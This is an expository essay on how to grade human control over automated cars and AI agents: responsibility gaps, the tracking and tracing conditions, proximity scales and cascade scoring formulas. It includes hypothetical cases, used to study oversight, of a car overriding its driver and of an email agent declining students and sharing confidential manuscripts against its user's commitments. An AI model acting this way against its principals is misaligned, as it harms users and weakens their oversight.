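# Measuring how much a human operator controls an autonomous system

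## What a grade of control is meant to measure

When a driver supervises a car that steers itself, what the car does depends partly on the driver and partly on people elsewhere, such as the engineers who designed the automation and the authority that allowed it on the road. Philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers have proposed several ways to grade how much control each of these people has, as a rank, a score or a number. Most of the proposals concern automated cars, and many come from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

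*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car for which such a grade would be useful. The car keeps its lane, detects and responds to other road users, and under normal circumstances completes a trip without help. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must watch the road throughout, and must take over when the car shows a message and sounds a loud signal. The car does not check whether the driver is watching. The manufacturer's advertising stresses how much the car can do alone. The car's software recognises objects using machine learning, based on data that the developers gathered in long tests on public roads.

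Suppose this car fails to recognise a cyclist and hits her. How much of that is the driver's doing? The driver switched the automation on and could perhaps have braked, but had no say in which road scenes the developers used for training or in the decision to build the car without any check on the driver's attention.

### Why "in control or not" is too coarse

Carmakers and regulators usually sort such cars by the levels, from 0 to 5, in SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) summarises the levels by what they require of the person in the driver's seat. Up to level 2, that person counts as driving and must supervise constantly, even if the automation steers and brakes. From level 3, the automation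 does the whole driving task, though at level 3 the person must resume driving on request. At level 4, the automation does not need a person to take over, but it works only under the conditions its makers designed it for. Level 5 has no such restriction.

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that the SAE scheme is still the prevalent one, but that the people who rely on it do not understand it as clearly as its makers intended. For example, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the car described above conditionally automated, which is the name for level 3, yet its driver must supervise constantly, as in level 2. More fundamentally, a level cannot serve as a grade of control because it describes how a car divides the work between person and machine. Two people in identical level 2 cars have very different control if one is alert and well trained and the other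 is asleep.

An operator can hold the controls and still be unable to act in time, so a yes-or-no test of whether the operator was in control is not enough. The Geneva and Vienna conventions on road traffic, of 1949 and 1968, suggest such a test, since they treat control as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. A sandstorm blocks the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to cross the distance, and the vehicle drops into a hole. Matthias argues that nobody would hold the technician responsible, even though nobody else was steering, because an operator with reduced control bears less responsibility or none.

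The problem is similar for a driver on a motorway, although the time involved is seconds rather than minutes. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, industry and government. The participants agreed that drivers' control at levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful, and that it is unrealistic to expect a level 3 driver to step in when needed. They also noted that some drivers do not know which mode the car is in. These are the opinions of a small group, but the paper cites studies of real drivers whose findings are consistent with them.

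Designers are in the opposite position. They are absent when the car moves, but whoever chose the training data helped determine which objects the car would miss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, conclude that presence is not enough for control and that closeness in space and time is not necessary for it. A person whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on is present but controls very little. A yes-or-no test puts that person in the same class as a pilot flying by hand, and it leaves out the designer.

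### The responsibility gap

Interest in grading control comes from a worry about blame. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which harm occurs and it is unclear who, if anyone, can fairly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose among suitable actions. This principle is easy to apply to an ordinary machine. By listing in the operating manual what the machine will do, the manufacturer passes control to the operator. A user who burns the house down with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no one expects that.

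Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias gives the example of a Mars vehicle that steers itself and learns from pictures of the ground it has already crossed. The vehicle falls into a hole, although the technician did not command it to go there. The programmer can argue that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the decision that led to the fall depended on data the vehicle collected on Mars. Matthias concludes that, for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility.

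Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that this puts too much weight on learning. Large organisations produced similar gaps long before machine learning, because so many people contribute to what they do that no one person is clearly to blame. An automated car involves still more parties, each of which may have a good excuse. Besides the driver and the manufacturer, there may be a software supplier, a second company that provides the machine learning, other drivers whose trips supplied the data, and separate agencies for standards, traffic rules and licences.

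They also distinguish four gaps that earlier writers had treated as one. A *culpability gap* exists when nobody can fairly be blamed, as after an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A *moral accountability gap* exists when people lose the ability to explain themselves to others. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient what the diagnosis is based on. A *public accountability gap* exists when public officials cannot explain their decisions to a public forum, for instance because a private company's software shaped those decisions. An *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm, when designers or users lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent it, as when engineers look only at the technical benefits of their product.

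A grade of control could bear on more than one of these. Investigators who grade a driver after a crash are mostly interested in culpability, while a manufacturer that grades the people around a prototype can still close an active responsibility gap by training them or changing the design. Some philosophers doubt that artificial intelligence opens any important new gap at all. If it does, the size of the gap may matter as well as its existence. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility we can attribute under leading theories and the amount we have a strong intuition that someone should bear.

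### Meaningful human control

The Delft proposals address this worry with the idea of meaningful human control, which is control that keeps people responsible for what an autonomous system does even when nobody steers it directly. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces it to a 2013 text by Article 36, a campaigning organisation. The principle was that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

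Many scholars and governments liked the principle but lacked a detailed account of what it required. Peter Asaro, a critic of such weapons, held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. M. Roorda thought commanders could keep enough control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures beforehand. To settle such disputes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two necessary conditions, adapted from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

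The first condition is *tracking*, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A reason is an intention, plan, goal or value that can explain or justify behaviour. The test is what the system would do if the facts or the people's reasons were different, since good behaviour so far does not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but did so by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system that fails the test resembles a person with a phobia, whose own mind causes the behaviour but who cannot change it on seeing a good reason to.

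For an automated car, they suggest, tracking means obeying all the traffic rules set by the public authority, and sometimes also the unwritten conventions of the road, but not necessarily an individual driver's own interpretation of those rules. A car that keeps to the speed limit against the wishes of an impatient driver can thus satisfy the condition, because it responds to the lawmakers' reasons. Control also depends on the car's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if road builders give it a separate lane, so that it never meets them. The definition leaves open whose reasons are relevant, which is a moral question. Tracking also does not guarantee good conduct, since a weapon that serves a commander's unlawful plan exactly as intended is tracking the commander's reasons.

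The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The standard example in philosophy is a driver who is too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but who is responsible because they earlier chose to drink while knowing they would drive. With automation, responsibility may trace back to someone else, such as a designer.

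Tracing also imposes requirements before anything goes wrong. In a car with assisted cruise control, engineers have to decide which operations to leave to the driver, then find out whether real drivers are able and motivated to perform them. Drivers who fall short may need new forms of training and licensing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give a simple example of failure, in which someone supervises an automated vehicle without knowing the traffic rules.

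In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mostly of "sufficient" responsiveness and of a threshold for how much reliability a given purpose requires, which implies that control comes in degrees. In 2022 Santoni de Sio and his later co-authors wrote explicitly that control "is not binary" and that several people can be in control of the same system at once, each meeting the two conditions to a different extent. They think a person's control becomes more meaningful as that person gains practical skill with the system and theoretical knowledge of it. They decline to say how much control someone must have before blame is fair, which they think depends on further philosophical, cultural and social questions. They also expect that notions such as responsibility will always be partly qualitative, whatever scale an engineer applies to them.

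### Influence and knowledge

The word "control" covers both causal influence and knowledge. Causal influence is how much difference a person's actions made to what the system did. Knowledge includes understanding the system and being aware of one's own duty. An assessor has to grade influence and knowledge separately because a person can have much of one and little of the other.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits very well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. A commander who sends it into battle therefore has a large influence on what happens next but a poor idea of what the weapon will do, while the programmers, who understand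 it better, have no part in the decision to attack.

Here the tracing condition fails and a responsibility gap opens, because no one person knows both parts of what the condition requires, even though the programmers and commanders together do. An assessor who pooled the group's knowledge would give it a high grade and overlook the gap, while one who looked only at causal influence would pick out the commander and miss the misunderstanding that makes blame doubtful. The law also has reasons to separate causal influence from knowledge and intention, since strict liability (liability without fault) requires little more than a causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires all three.

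### Ranks and quantities

Grades also differ in what arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale fixes only an order, so any other labels in the same order would work equally well. If an assessor scores a driver's understanding of a system at 2 out of 6 and a designer's at 4, the designer understands the system better, but not necessarily twice as well, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. A ratio scale, like those for length and mass, has equal units and a true zero, so "twice as much" has a definite meaning.

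A comparison of averages can depend on how the points of a scale are numbered. Suppose one car's driver scores 2 for understanding the system and 5 for understanding the duty to supervise it, while another car's driver scores 4 for both. The averages are 3.5 and 4, so the second driver seems better placed. If we relabel the six points as 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10, which keeps their order, the first driver's scores become 2 and 9. That driver's average is now 5.5, which is higher than the second driver's 4, although nothing about the drivers has changed. The lowest scores are 2 and 4 under either labelling, so comparing them gives the same result.

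The proposed measures use different kinds of scale. The *proximity scale*, which orders people and their reasons by how close they are to a piece of the system's behaviour, gives only ranks. The *evaluation cascade*, a table that scores people on four aspects of tracing, uses a six-point scale and combines the scores by taking highest and lowest values. An ordinal scale allows this if a 3 on one aspect means roughly the same as a 3 on another. A *causal share* is a number for how much one agent contributed to an outcome. Shares of 0.6 for a driver and 0.3 for a manufacturer mean that the driver contributed twice as much only if the shares are on a ratio scale, and writing a grade as a decimal does not create one. Causal shares need not add up to one, so 0.6 does not necessarily mean 60 per cent of the whole.

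## Placing people and their reasons by closeness to the behaviour

Before assessors can score anyone's understanding of an automated car or calculate anyone's influence on it, they need to know who was involved and roughly how directly each person is connected with what the car did. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) proposed the proximity scale for this purpose in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. They wanted engineers and policymakers to be able to apply the tracking condition. Without a common framework, they argue, designers could choose the relevant reasons arbitrarily.

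The assessor picks one piece of behaviour, asks why it happened, notes whose reason each answer gives, and orders the reasons from the nearest ("proximal") to the most distant ("distal"). Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a car that steers right on a motorway. The driver wanted to take the exit because she was going home, and she was going home so that she could go to bed early and do well at work the next day. All of these reasons explain the turn, and the wish to take the exit is the nearest.

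### Intentions, plans and the question "why?"

The idea of explaining one action by a series of reasons comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). Anscombe held that people act intentionally when it makes sense to ask them "why?" and to expect a reason in reply. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. He works the pump to fill a house's tank with water he knows is poisoned, and he fills the tank to kill the people who live there. These are all descriptions of one action. The pump also clicks, but he has no purpose in making it click, so the clicking is not part of the series.

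An assessor who follows Anscombe will therefore leave causes that are not reasons off the list. A dirty camera might explain why a car failed to brake, but it is not a person's reason for acting. The owner's decision to save money by skipping the car's service could be such a reason.

Anscombe also noticed that some intentions are closer to action than others. A person can open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to see a film tonight without having done anything about it yet. Michael Bratman, another philosopher, later argued that intentions about the future are usually parts of larger plans, which people use to coordinate their activities over time and with one another. Someone who plans to catch a six o'clock flight does not keep reconsidering it, and will not agree to a meeting across town at half past five. Alfred Mele called intentions about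 what to do now "proximal" and intentions about what to do later "distal".

Plans like these belong to individuals, so to include shared reasons, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use Joseph Raz's argument that rules and norms are also reasons, because they organise what people intend from moment to moment. They credit Donald Davidson with the observation that an explanation of an action can stretch or shrink like an accordion, depending on how many reasons it includes. The scale therefore runs from a driver's present intention, through plans, to the laws and values of a whole society.

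However, Anscombe thought the concept of intention was mainly useful for explaining what people do, and that physical accounts are better at identifying causes. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio instead order reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour, but a reason can help explain behaviour without influencing it much. The driver's ambition to do well at work helps explain why the car turned right, but the car would have made the same turn if she had been going home to watch television. An assessor therefore cannot tell from a reason's place in the series how much difference it made.

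### Michon's levels of driving

The other source of the scale is traffic psychology. In 1985, the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three kinds of task. Salvucci (2006) explains in *Modeling Driver Behavior* that operational tasks involve working the controls to keep the car stable, tactical tasks involve dealing safely with the surroundings and other vehicles, and strategic tasks involve higher-level thinking. Pressing the brake is operational, overtaking is tactical, and planning the trip is strategic. Higher-level choices limit lower-level ones. For example, a driver who has chosen a route must turn at particular junctions.

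Mecacci and Santoni de Sio match strategic tasks to distal intentions and operational tasks to proximal ones. Michon has three levels and Bratman two kinds of intention, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not think this mismatch matters, because both schemes divide a continuous range and an assessor can make as many divisions as a case needs. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, uses four divisions: moral, strategic, tactical and operational. In one of its examples, a driver has a tactical reason to change lanes smoothly, and the car follows that reason only if the driver considers the lane change smooth.

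Michon's model mostly concerns one driver and one vehicle. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio derive a simple notion of control from it, in which someone controls a car to the extent that the car responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations. They think this notion is too easy to satisfy when the car is automated. A person who chose only the destination would count as being in control, even if they understood very little about how the car got there. So would the automation, since the car's movements correspond to its commands, but nobody can hold software responsible for a crash.

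Tracking is more demanding because only human reasons count, and those of people other than the driver count too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say a system should follow these reasons as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of the room. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat roads, signs and traffic norms as parts of the system because they reflect the intentions of designers, policymakers and society. They conclude that people could do less of the driving and still have more control over it if cars responded well to the intentions of people other than the driver.

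### An overtaking car

Suppose a partly automated car is behind a slow lorry on a motorway, in a country that drives on the right. The driver flicks the indicator, and the car checks the left lane, moves over and passes. The behaviour to explain is the move to the left. The driver wants to pass the lorry because she has a flight to catch. The car passes on the left and keeps to the speed limit because lawmakers require both for safety.

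| Reason | Whose reason | Kind | When it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the slow lorry | Driver | Tactical | Seconds earlier |
| Reach the airport by six | Driver | Strategic | That morning |
| Pass on the left, within the speed limit | Lawmakers | Norm | Decades earlier |
| Let people travel without endangering others | The public | Value | No definite date |

The driver has more than one place on the scale, so an assessor has to place the reasons first and then place people by their reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio expect that drivers will typically have near reasons and governments distant ones, but there can be exceptions. A traffic controller who closes the left lane with an overhead sign works for a public authority, yet her reason for closing it may be as recent as the driver's wish to pass.

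Nothing in the table belongs to Michon's operational level. The automation set the steering angle, and nobody in the car intended that exact angle. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that this is normal even without automation. Train passengers intend to be somewhere at a certain time but have no intentions about when the train should brake.

After ordering the reasons, the assessor still has to find out which of them the car tracks by asking what it would do if each were different. If the driver cancels the indicator, the car should stay in its lane. If a sign forbids overtaking on this stretch, a car that tracks the lawmakers' reasons should stay behind the lorry even though the driver has signalled. If the flight is two hours late, the car probably has no way to detect this, so any change in its behaviour depends on the driver. A car could track the nearest reason and none of the others.

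Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think something like this happened in 2016, when a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. He was using Autopilot, a level 2 system he was supposed to supervise. The car responded to his near intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked, and it took over the steering when he wanted it to. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that intention when he stopped supervising. It failed to detect the lorry, and its designers had not made it slow down gradually and stop in the emergency lane when he did not respond to its warnings. In this case, better automation would have given him more control.

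A car's design partly determines whose reasons it follows. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that some automated systems may respond more to the distant reasons of people higher up the chain of design and operation, while others may respond more to the near reasons of the driver.

### When time and simplicity disagree

According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, time and complexity determine whether a reason is near or distant. Near reasons usually arise shortly before the behaviour and are usually simple, meaning that they can't be broken down much further. An intention to drive home consists of smaller intentions to take certain roads, which in turn consist of intentions to brake, turn and accelerate.

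These factors can rank the same reasons differently. Suppose two years before the trip to the airport, an engineer programmed the car to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead so that it would have room to brake. This helps explain why the car did not drive right up to the lorry before moving left. The engineer's reason is much simpler than the driver's plan to reach the airport, which involves dozens of turns and lane changes, so it is closer to the behaviour in simplicity, though much further away in time.

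Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give no rule for weighing time against simplicity, so an assessor could rank these two reasons either way. The two factors together give only a partial order. A reason that is both simpler and more recent than another is nearer to the behaviour, but if it is simpler and older, the two have no definite order.

They consider someone on Earth who intends to steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater. The vehicle responds about 14 minutes later. They argue that this delay does not affect the scale, because only the relative distances of the reasons matter. That is true if the delay is the same for every reason. If three reasons arose one second, three hours and five years before the behaviour, adding 14 minutes to each leaves their order unchanged. But a delay that applies to only one reason can change the order, and here the delays differ. The engineer's reason took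 two years to affect this manoeuvre, while the driver's wish to pass took seconds.

The scale also gives only ranks, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that proximity is "not meant to be an absolute value". A reason's rank can depend on which other reasons are listed. If we added her wish for a relaxing holiday as a separate reason between the trip plan and the traffic law, the law would move from third place to fourth. An assessor therefore cannot compare a third place in one case with a third place in another.

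### Which reason should win

An order without units is still enough for some purposes. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest two rules that a highly automated car could follow:

1. Respond to a near reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the nearest.

Two invented drivers illustrate the rules. Lucy is driving home by hand in thick fog. Her car beeps, cuts the engine and steers gently around a wreck she had not seen. She had intended to drive straight on, but she also intended to get home safely, and the car gave priority to this more distant intention. John comes to the same wreck with his autopilot on. He knows he has a duty to help but does not want to, so when the car slows down he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to put on his safety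 vest and get out. The legal duty to help took priority over both his wish to accelerate and his plan to go home.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say their two rules favour safety and regulation over individual freedom, and that other rules could give drivers more say. They do not advocate cars like John's. The order of the reasons does not determine which of them a car should track.

The rules are also unclear in some cases. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the driver tries to swerve across a solid white line, which traffic law forbids. Under rule 1, the car should not allow the swerve, because it conflicts with a more distant reason, the traffic law. But the law itself conflicts here with protecting life, which is more distant still. If the law no longer counts once a more distant reason overrides it, the car should allow the swerve. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not say whether it still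 counts. Other researchers have written formulas that both rank and weigh reasons.

One objection is that a car would need to understand language and meaning to recognise people's reasons and notice when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the car is only one part of the system, and that the people in the system, or clever design, can make it responsive to reasons. For example, a barrier between two lanes prevents overtaking, as the road authority intended, without software that understands why. Such design works for conflicts that designers can foresee, but less well for John's car, since something or someone has to distinguish a crash with injured people from an abandoned vehicle.

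### Near people with little control

John had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the pedal, so his intentions were the closest to the vehicle's behaviour, but they had no effect on it.

Real drivers can be in a similar position because they are slow to react. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) cites research in which drivers needed 2 to 26 seconds to take over from the automation. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 56 metres in 2 seconds and about 720 metres in 26 seconds. A driver who needs the full 26 seconds may have the nearest reason to brake, but cannot affect what the car does over those 720 metres.

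People far from the behaviour also differ in how much control they have. The engineer who chose the two-second gap influenced every trip by every car of that model. Millions of people value safe travel, but hardly any of them have affected how a particular car overtakes.

John's case also suggests that a single line is too simple. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that the more complex reasons affect behaviour only through nearer ones. In an ordinary car, traffic law usually works through the driver, who knows the rules and decides to follow them. In John's car, the duty to help worked through the engineers' programming and bypassed his intentions. The law can therefore affect the car's behaviour by at least two routes, and an assessor who puts every reason on one line doesn't record which route each one took.

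### Adding the vehicle and the road

Calvert and colleagues extend the scale to the whole traffic system. They keep a row for people, in which they name designers and policymakers, and add one row for the vehicle and another for infrastructure. Each row runs from near to distant and shows the reasons people have built into that part of the system and the components that put them into effect. In the vehicle row, the control software's goals and limits are near and vehicle legislation is distant. In the infrastructure row, traffic lights are near and the reasons behind the road's design are distant.

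The engineer's two-second gap is a limit in the control software, so it belongs at the near end of the vehicle row, however old it is. Closeness here depends on how directly something acts on the car. Calvert and colleagues do not apply this idea consistently. They first discuss the automated driving control system among the vehicle's more distant components, noting that engineers program almost all of it in advance, but later call it one of two "proximal" components, along with the driver.

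They admit that the placing of some components is "open to discussion", but they do not think the exact location is critical. This is reasonable if designers use the framework as a checklist to make sure they have not forgotten any part of the system. The uncertainty is a more serious problem for an assessor who wants to say that one person was closer to a crash than another, because a different placing could reverse the answer.

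Calvert and colleagues also consider how control can improve while cars are in use. In *implicit proximal updating*, drivers and software may learn from experience, as when a near-collision teaches a driver to leave a longer gap. In *explicit distal updating*, someone outside the car deliberately makes a change, such as sending a software update or training the driver. Regulators can require such changes, so regulators belong on the list even if they had nothing to do with a particular manoeuvre. Updates also make it harder to date a reason. If the manufacturer reviewed the two-second gap last week and kept it, an assessor could call the reason two years old or one week old.

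In 2025 Calvert generalised the framework to autonomous systems of any kind. He sorts people and subsystems into three layers:

- The nearest layer contains the technology, its user, and any remote supervisor.
- The middle layer contains designers and manufacturers, user training, and the surroundings in which the technology operates.
- The outer layer contains government, regulators and society.

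A remote supervisor could be hundreds of kilometres from the car. Calvert puts this person on the boundary between near and distant, but includes them in the nearest layer because they can directly affect the system's behaviour. Directness therefore matters more to him than physical distance. His middle layer is harder to reconcile with that choice, because it groups a pedestrian in front of the car with the manufacturer. It also includes the physical surroundings, although the 2023 framework counted traffic lights as near.

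Calvert also says that distant reasons explain why a system adopts a strategy, and near reasons explain how it carries the strategy out. This test is useful in simple cases. The driver's flight explains why the car is on the motorway, while the two-second gap affects how it drives there. But whether a reason explains "why" or "how" depends on which action the assessor starts from. The wish to pass the lorry explains why the car moved left, but it is also part of how the driver tried to reach the airport on time.

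He finds tracking harder to capture in the framework than tracing, which concerns people's understanding. Assessors can use the framework to see where to look for people with relevant reasons. But the people in each layer may have many reasons, which assessors must define and check separately for every system.

### Good steps that add up to a bad pattern

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the distinction between near and distant reasons to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group and can decline meetings on her behalf. Each refusal has a good reason, such as that she is already busy or the topic is unimportant. Over a week, however, the agent turns away a disproportionate number of students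 who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She is committed to mentoring her students and would object to this pattern, but she could not see it in any single decision.

The system could make a similar mistake with unpublished manuscripts. Each time it forwards one, the recipient has asked for it and it is relevant to the conversation. But after half a dozen such messages, the system has shared confidential work more widely than the group leader's duty of confidentiality allows.

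Baum and colleagues describe distant reasons as remote in time from the action and broad in meaning, and the commitment to mentoring is both. In these examples the system follows the near reasons well and the distant ones badly, but whether an assessor notices this depends on which behaviour they choose to explain. If they looked at one declined meeting, the system would seem to do what its user wanted. They would see the failure only by looking at all of the week's declined meetings together. Navigation software that sends each driver down the same quiet street has a similar problem. Each route may be the quickest for that driver, while the residents and the local council object to the total traffic.

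Supervising one action at a time would not solve the problem and would remove most of the benefit of delegating. Baum and colleagues propose that the user set out a "normative agenda" in advance. The agenda would state what the system is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. The user would then review what the system did and revise the agenda. The research group leader might add, for instance, that the system should ask her before declining a second meeting with the same student.

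The agenda also restricts whose reasons count. It contains the reasons the user has because of her roles, such as supervisor or employee. She ought to act on these reasons even if she does not feel like it, a distinction that Baum and colleagues take from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp. Their argument rests on invented examples, which show that a system can follow near reasons while missing distant ones, but not how often this happens.

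A user cannot list all her distant reasons in advance, because she may realise that she cares about something only when she sees the system ignore it. Baum and colleagues accept this, which is why they want users to keep revising the agenda. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes a related problem in creative work with generative AI, where someone using an image generator may begin with only a vague idea and decide what they want after seeing what it produces. The paper proposes a broader version of tracking, in which people have room to form, test and revise their reasons as they work, and the revised reasons change what the system produces next. The date of the list therefore matters to an assessor. A list made at the start of the work will omit reasons that the person formed later, and one made at the end may include reasons that they did not yet have when the system acted.

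## Scoring whether anyone understands the system and their own duty

The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand the car and their own responsibility for it. The proximity scale ranks people but does not show whether any of them has this understanding. In *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019) proposed the evaluation cascade to score how far people meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and colleagues, who include all the cascade's developers, expect mostly engineers and policymakers to use it, and these users can add detail as they need.

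The cascade covers four aspects:

1. *Operational control*: how far the agent acts directly on the car's movements.
2. *Involvement*: how far a human agent takes part.
3. *Understanding and use*: how well the agent can understand the system and work with it.
4. *Duty*: how well the agent can understand their own moral responsibility for the system.

Understanding and duty come directly from the tracing condition. Operational control and involvement are preconditions for it, because there is nothing to control if nothing operates the vehicle, and human control by definition requires a human to be involved.

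A rater scores each agent on each aspect using a six-point Likert scale, which psychologists use in questionnaires to measure how much of something people perceive. The published scores are out of 5, so the scale presumably runs from 0 to 5.

### Combining the scores

The rater then works down the list of aspects in three steps:

1. For each aspect, keep the highest score that any agent has.
2. Compare it with the result for the aspect above, and keep the lower of the two. This is the aspect's "critical score".
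3. Use the critical score for duty as the final score.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues justify the first step by arguing that if one agent performs an aspect perfectly, control may already be guaranteed. Because of the second step, a good score further down cannot make up for a bad one above it. If s(p, a) is the score of agent p on aspect a, the final score is

F = minₐ maxₚ s(p, a)

or, in words, the lowest of the four best scores. The order of the aspects affects the critical scores along the way, but not F, since the lowest of four numbers is the same in any order.

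The published example is a dual-mode car, which a person can drive by hand or leave to the automation. It scores 5 for operational control, 4 for involvement, 2 for understanding and 2 for duty. Each critical score after the first is the lower of the current score and the previous critical score, so the critical scores are 5, 4, 2 and 2, and the car ends at 2 out of 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues found it fairly easy to establish who or what was operating the car. The final score is low because nobody understood well enough what the system does in practice or what their own responsibility for it was.

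It is unclear how badly people did on duty. If the published 2 is a critical score, we can conclude only that someone scored at least 2 on duty. The 2 for understanding would have capped any higher score, so a designer with a perfect 5 for duty would have produced the same four numbers.

A dual-mode car also needs separate scores for each mode. An experienced driver might deserve 5 on every aspect when driving by hand. If a rater reused that driver's understanding score for the automated mode, ordinary driving skill would count as knowledge of the automation.

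### Why the automation has scores

Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that the critical score comes from the highest score "from all human agents". But in their example, they attribute the 5 for operational control and the 4 for involvement to the car's automated control system, not to a human.

For operational control, there is a good reason to depart from the stated rule. When the automation is driving, no human steers or brakes, so the best human score would be 0 or close to it, and that score would cap every score below it. Every self-driving car would then get the lowest possible grade, however well its designers understood it. This would contradict the main idea of meaningful human control, which is that people can have it without steering.

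Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) make this exception explicit in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*. They adapt the cascade to a robot that searches burning buildings, makes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones to a human operator. A rater scores the operator and the robot separately on operational control and keeps the higher score, but scores only the operator on the other aspects.

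The 4 for involvement is harder to explain. It may describe how much the automation leaves for a person to do, but Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not say so. It did not affect the dual-mode car's final score, which depended on the 2s. It could matter in another case, because a rater who gives software a high score for involvement might not notice that hardly any human was involved.

### When two people each know half

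The cascade has a more serious problem, which is that the best scores can come from different people. Suppose an engineer knows exactly which objects a partly automated car tends to miss, but thinks that crashes are the driver's problem. The driver accepts full responsibility, but believes that the car can see everything. With the automation switched on, a rater might give these scores:

| | Operational control | Involvement | Understanding and use | Duty |
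|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 5 | – | – | – |
| Driver | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Engineer | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Best score | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The final score is 4 out of 5, twice that of the published car. But tracing requires one person to understand both the system and their own duty, and nobody here does. The same is true of the programmers and commanders of the autonomous weapon.

A stricter rule takes each person's lowest score first and then keeps the best person:

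G = maxₚ minₐ s(p, a)

G can never be higher than F. If one person scores at least 3 on every aspect, the best score on every aspect is also at least 3. The reverse is not true, because different people may have the best scores on different aspects. In this example, the driver and the engineer each have a lowest score of 0, so G is 0.

However, this rule is too strict for automated cars. If the engineer takes a course on professional responsibility and her score for duty rises from 1 to 5, she meets the tracing condition, but G is still 0 because she is not steering the car. The rule again requires the responsible person to also have operational control.

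A compromise is to score operational control separately, since software can supply it. The rater finds each person's lowest score on involvement, understanding and duty, then takes the highest of these. The final score is that number or the best score for operational control, whichever is lower.

| Rule | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the best scores (the cascade) | 4 | 4 |
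| Best person's lowest score on all four aspects | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 1 | 4 |

Only the compromise reflects the change that matters for tracing. It requires the same person to be involved with the car and to understand it, because an outside researcher may know the car's faults perfectly without having designed or used it.

Some of the cascade's developers have reasoned in the stricter way. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (2020), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues examine three crashes of partly automated cars and judge each group on both halves of tracing. They think drivers should realise that others may hold them responsible for a crash. But drivers who only monitor a car lose track of what is happening and react slowly, so they cannot do what is required of them. Designers know the limits of their cars but only partly recognise their own responsibility. The paper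 concludes that neither group meets the condition, so there is a gap in control. A rater who kept the best score on each aspect could have combined the designers' knowledge with the drivers' sense of duty and found no gap.

The evidence about designers is weak, though. Calvert and colleagues infer designers' attitude mainly from the disclaimers that many companies use to protect themselves from legal and moral blame. But a company's lawyers may write such a disclaimer regardless of what its engineers believe about their own responsibility.

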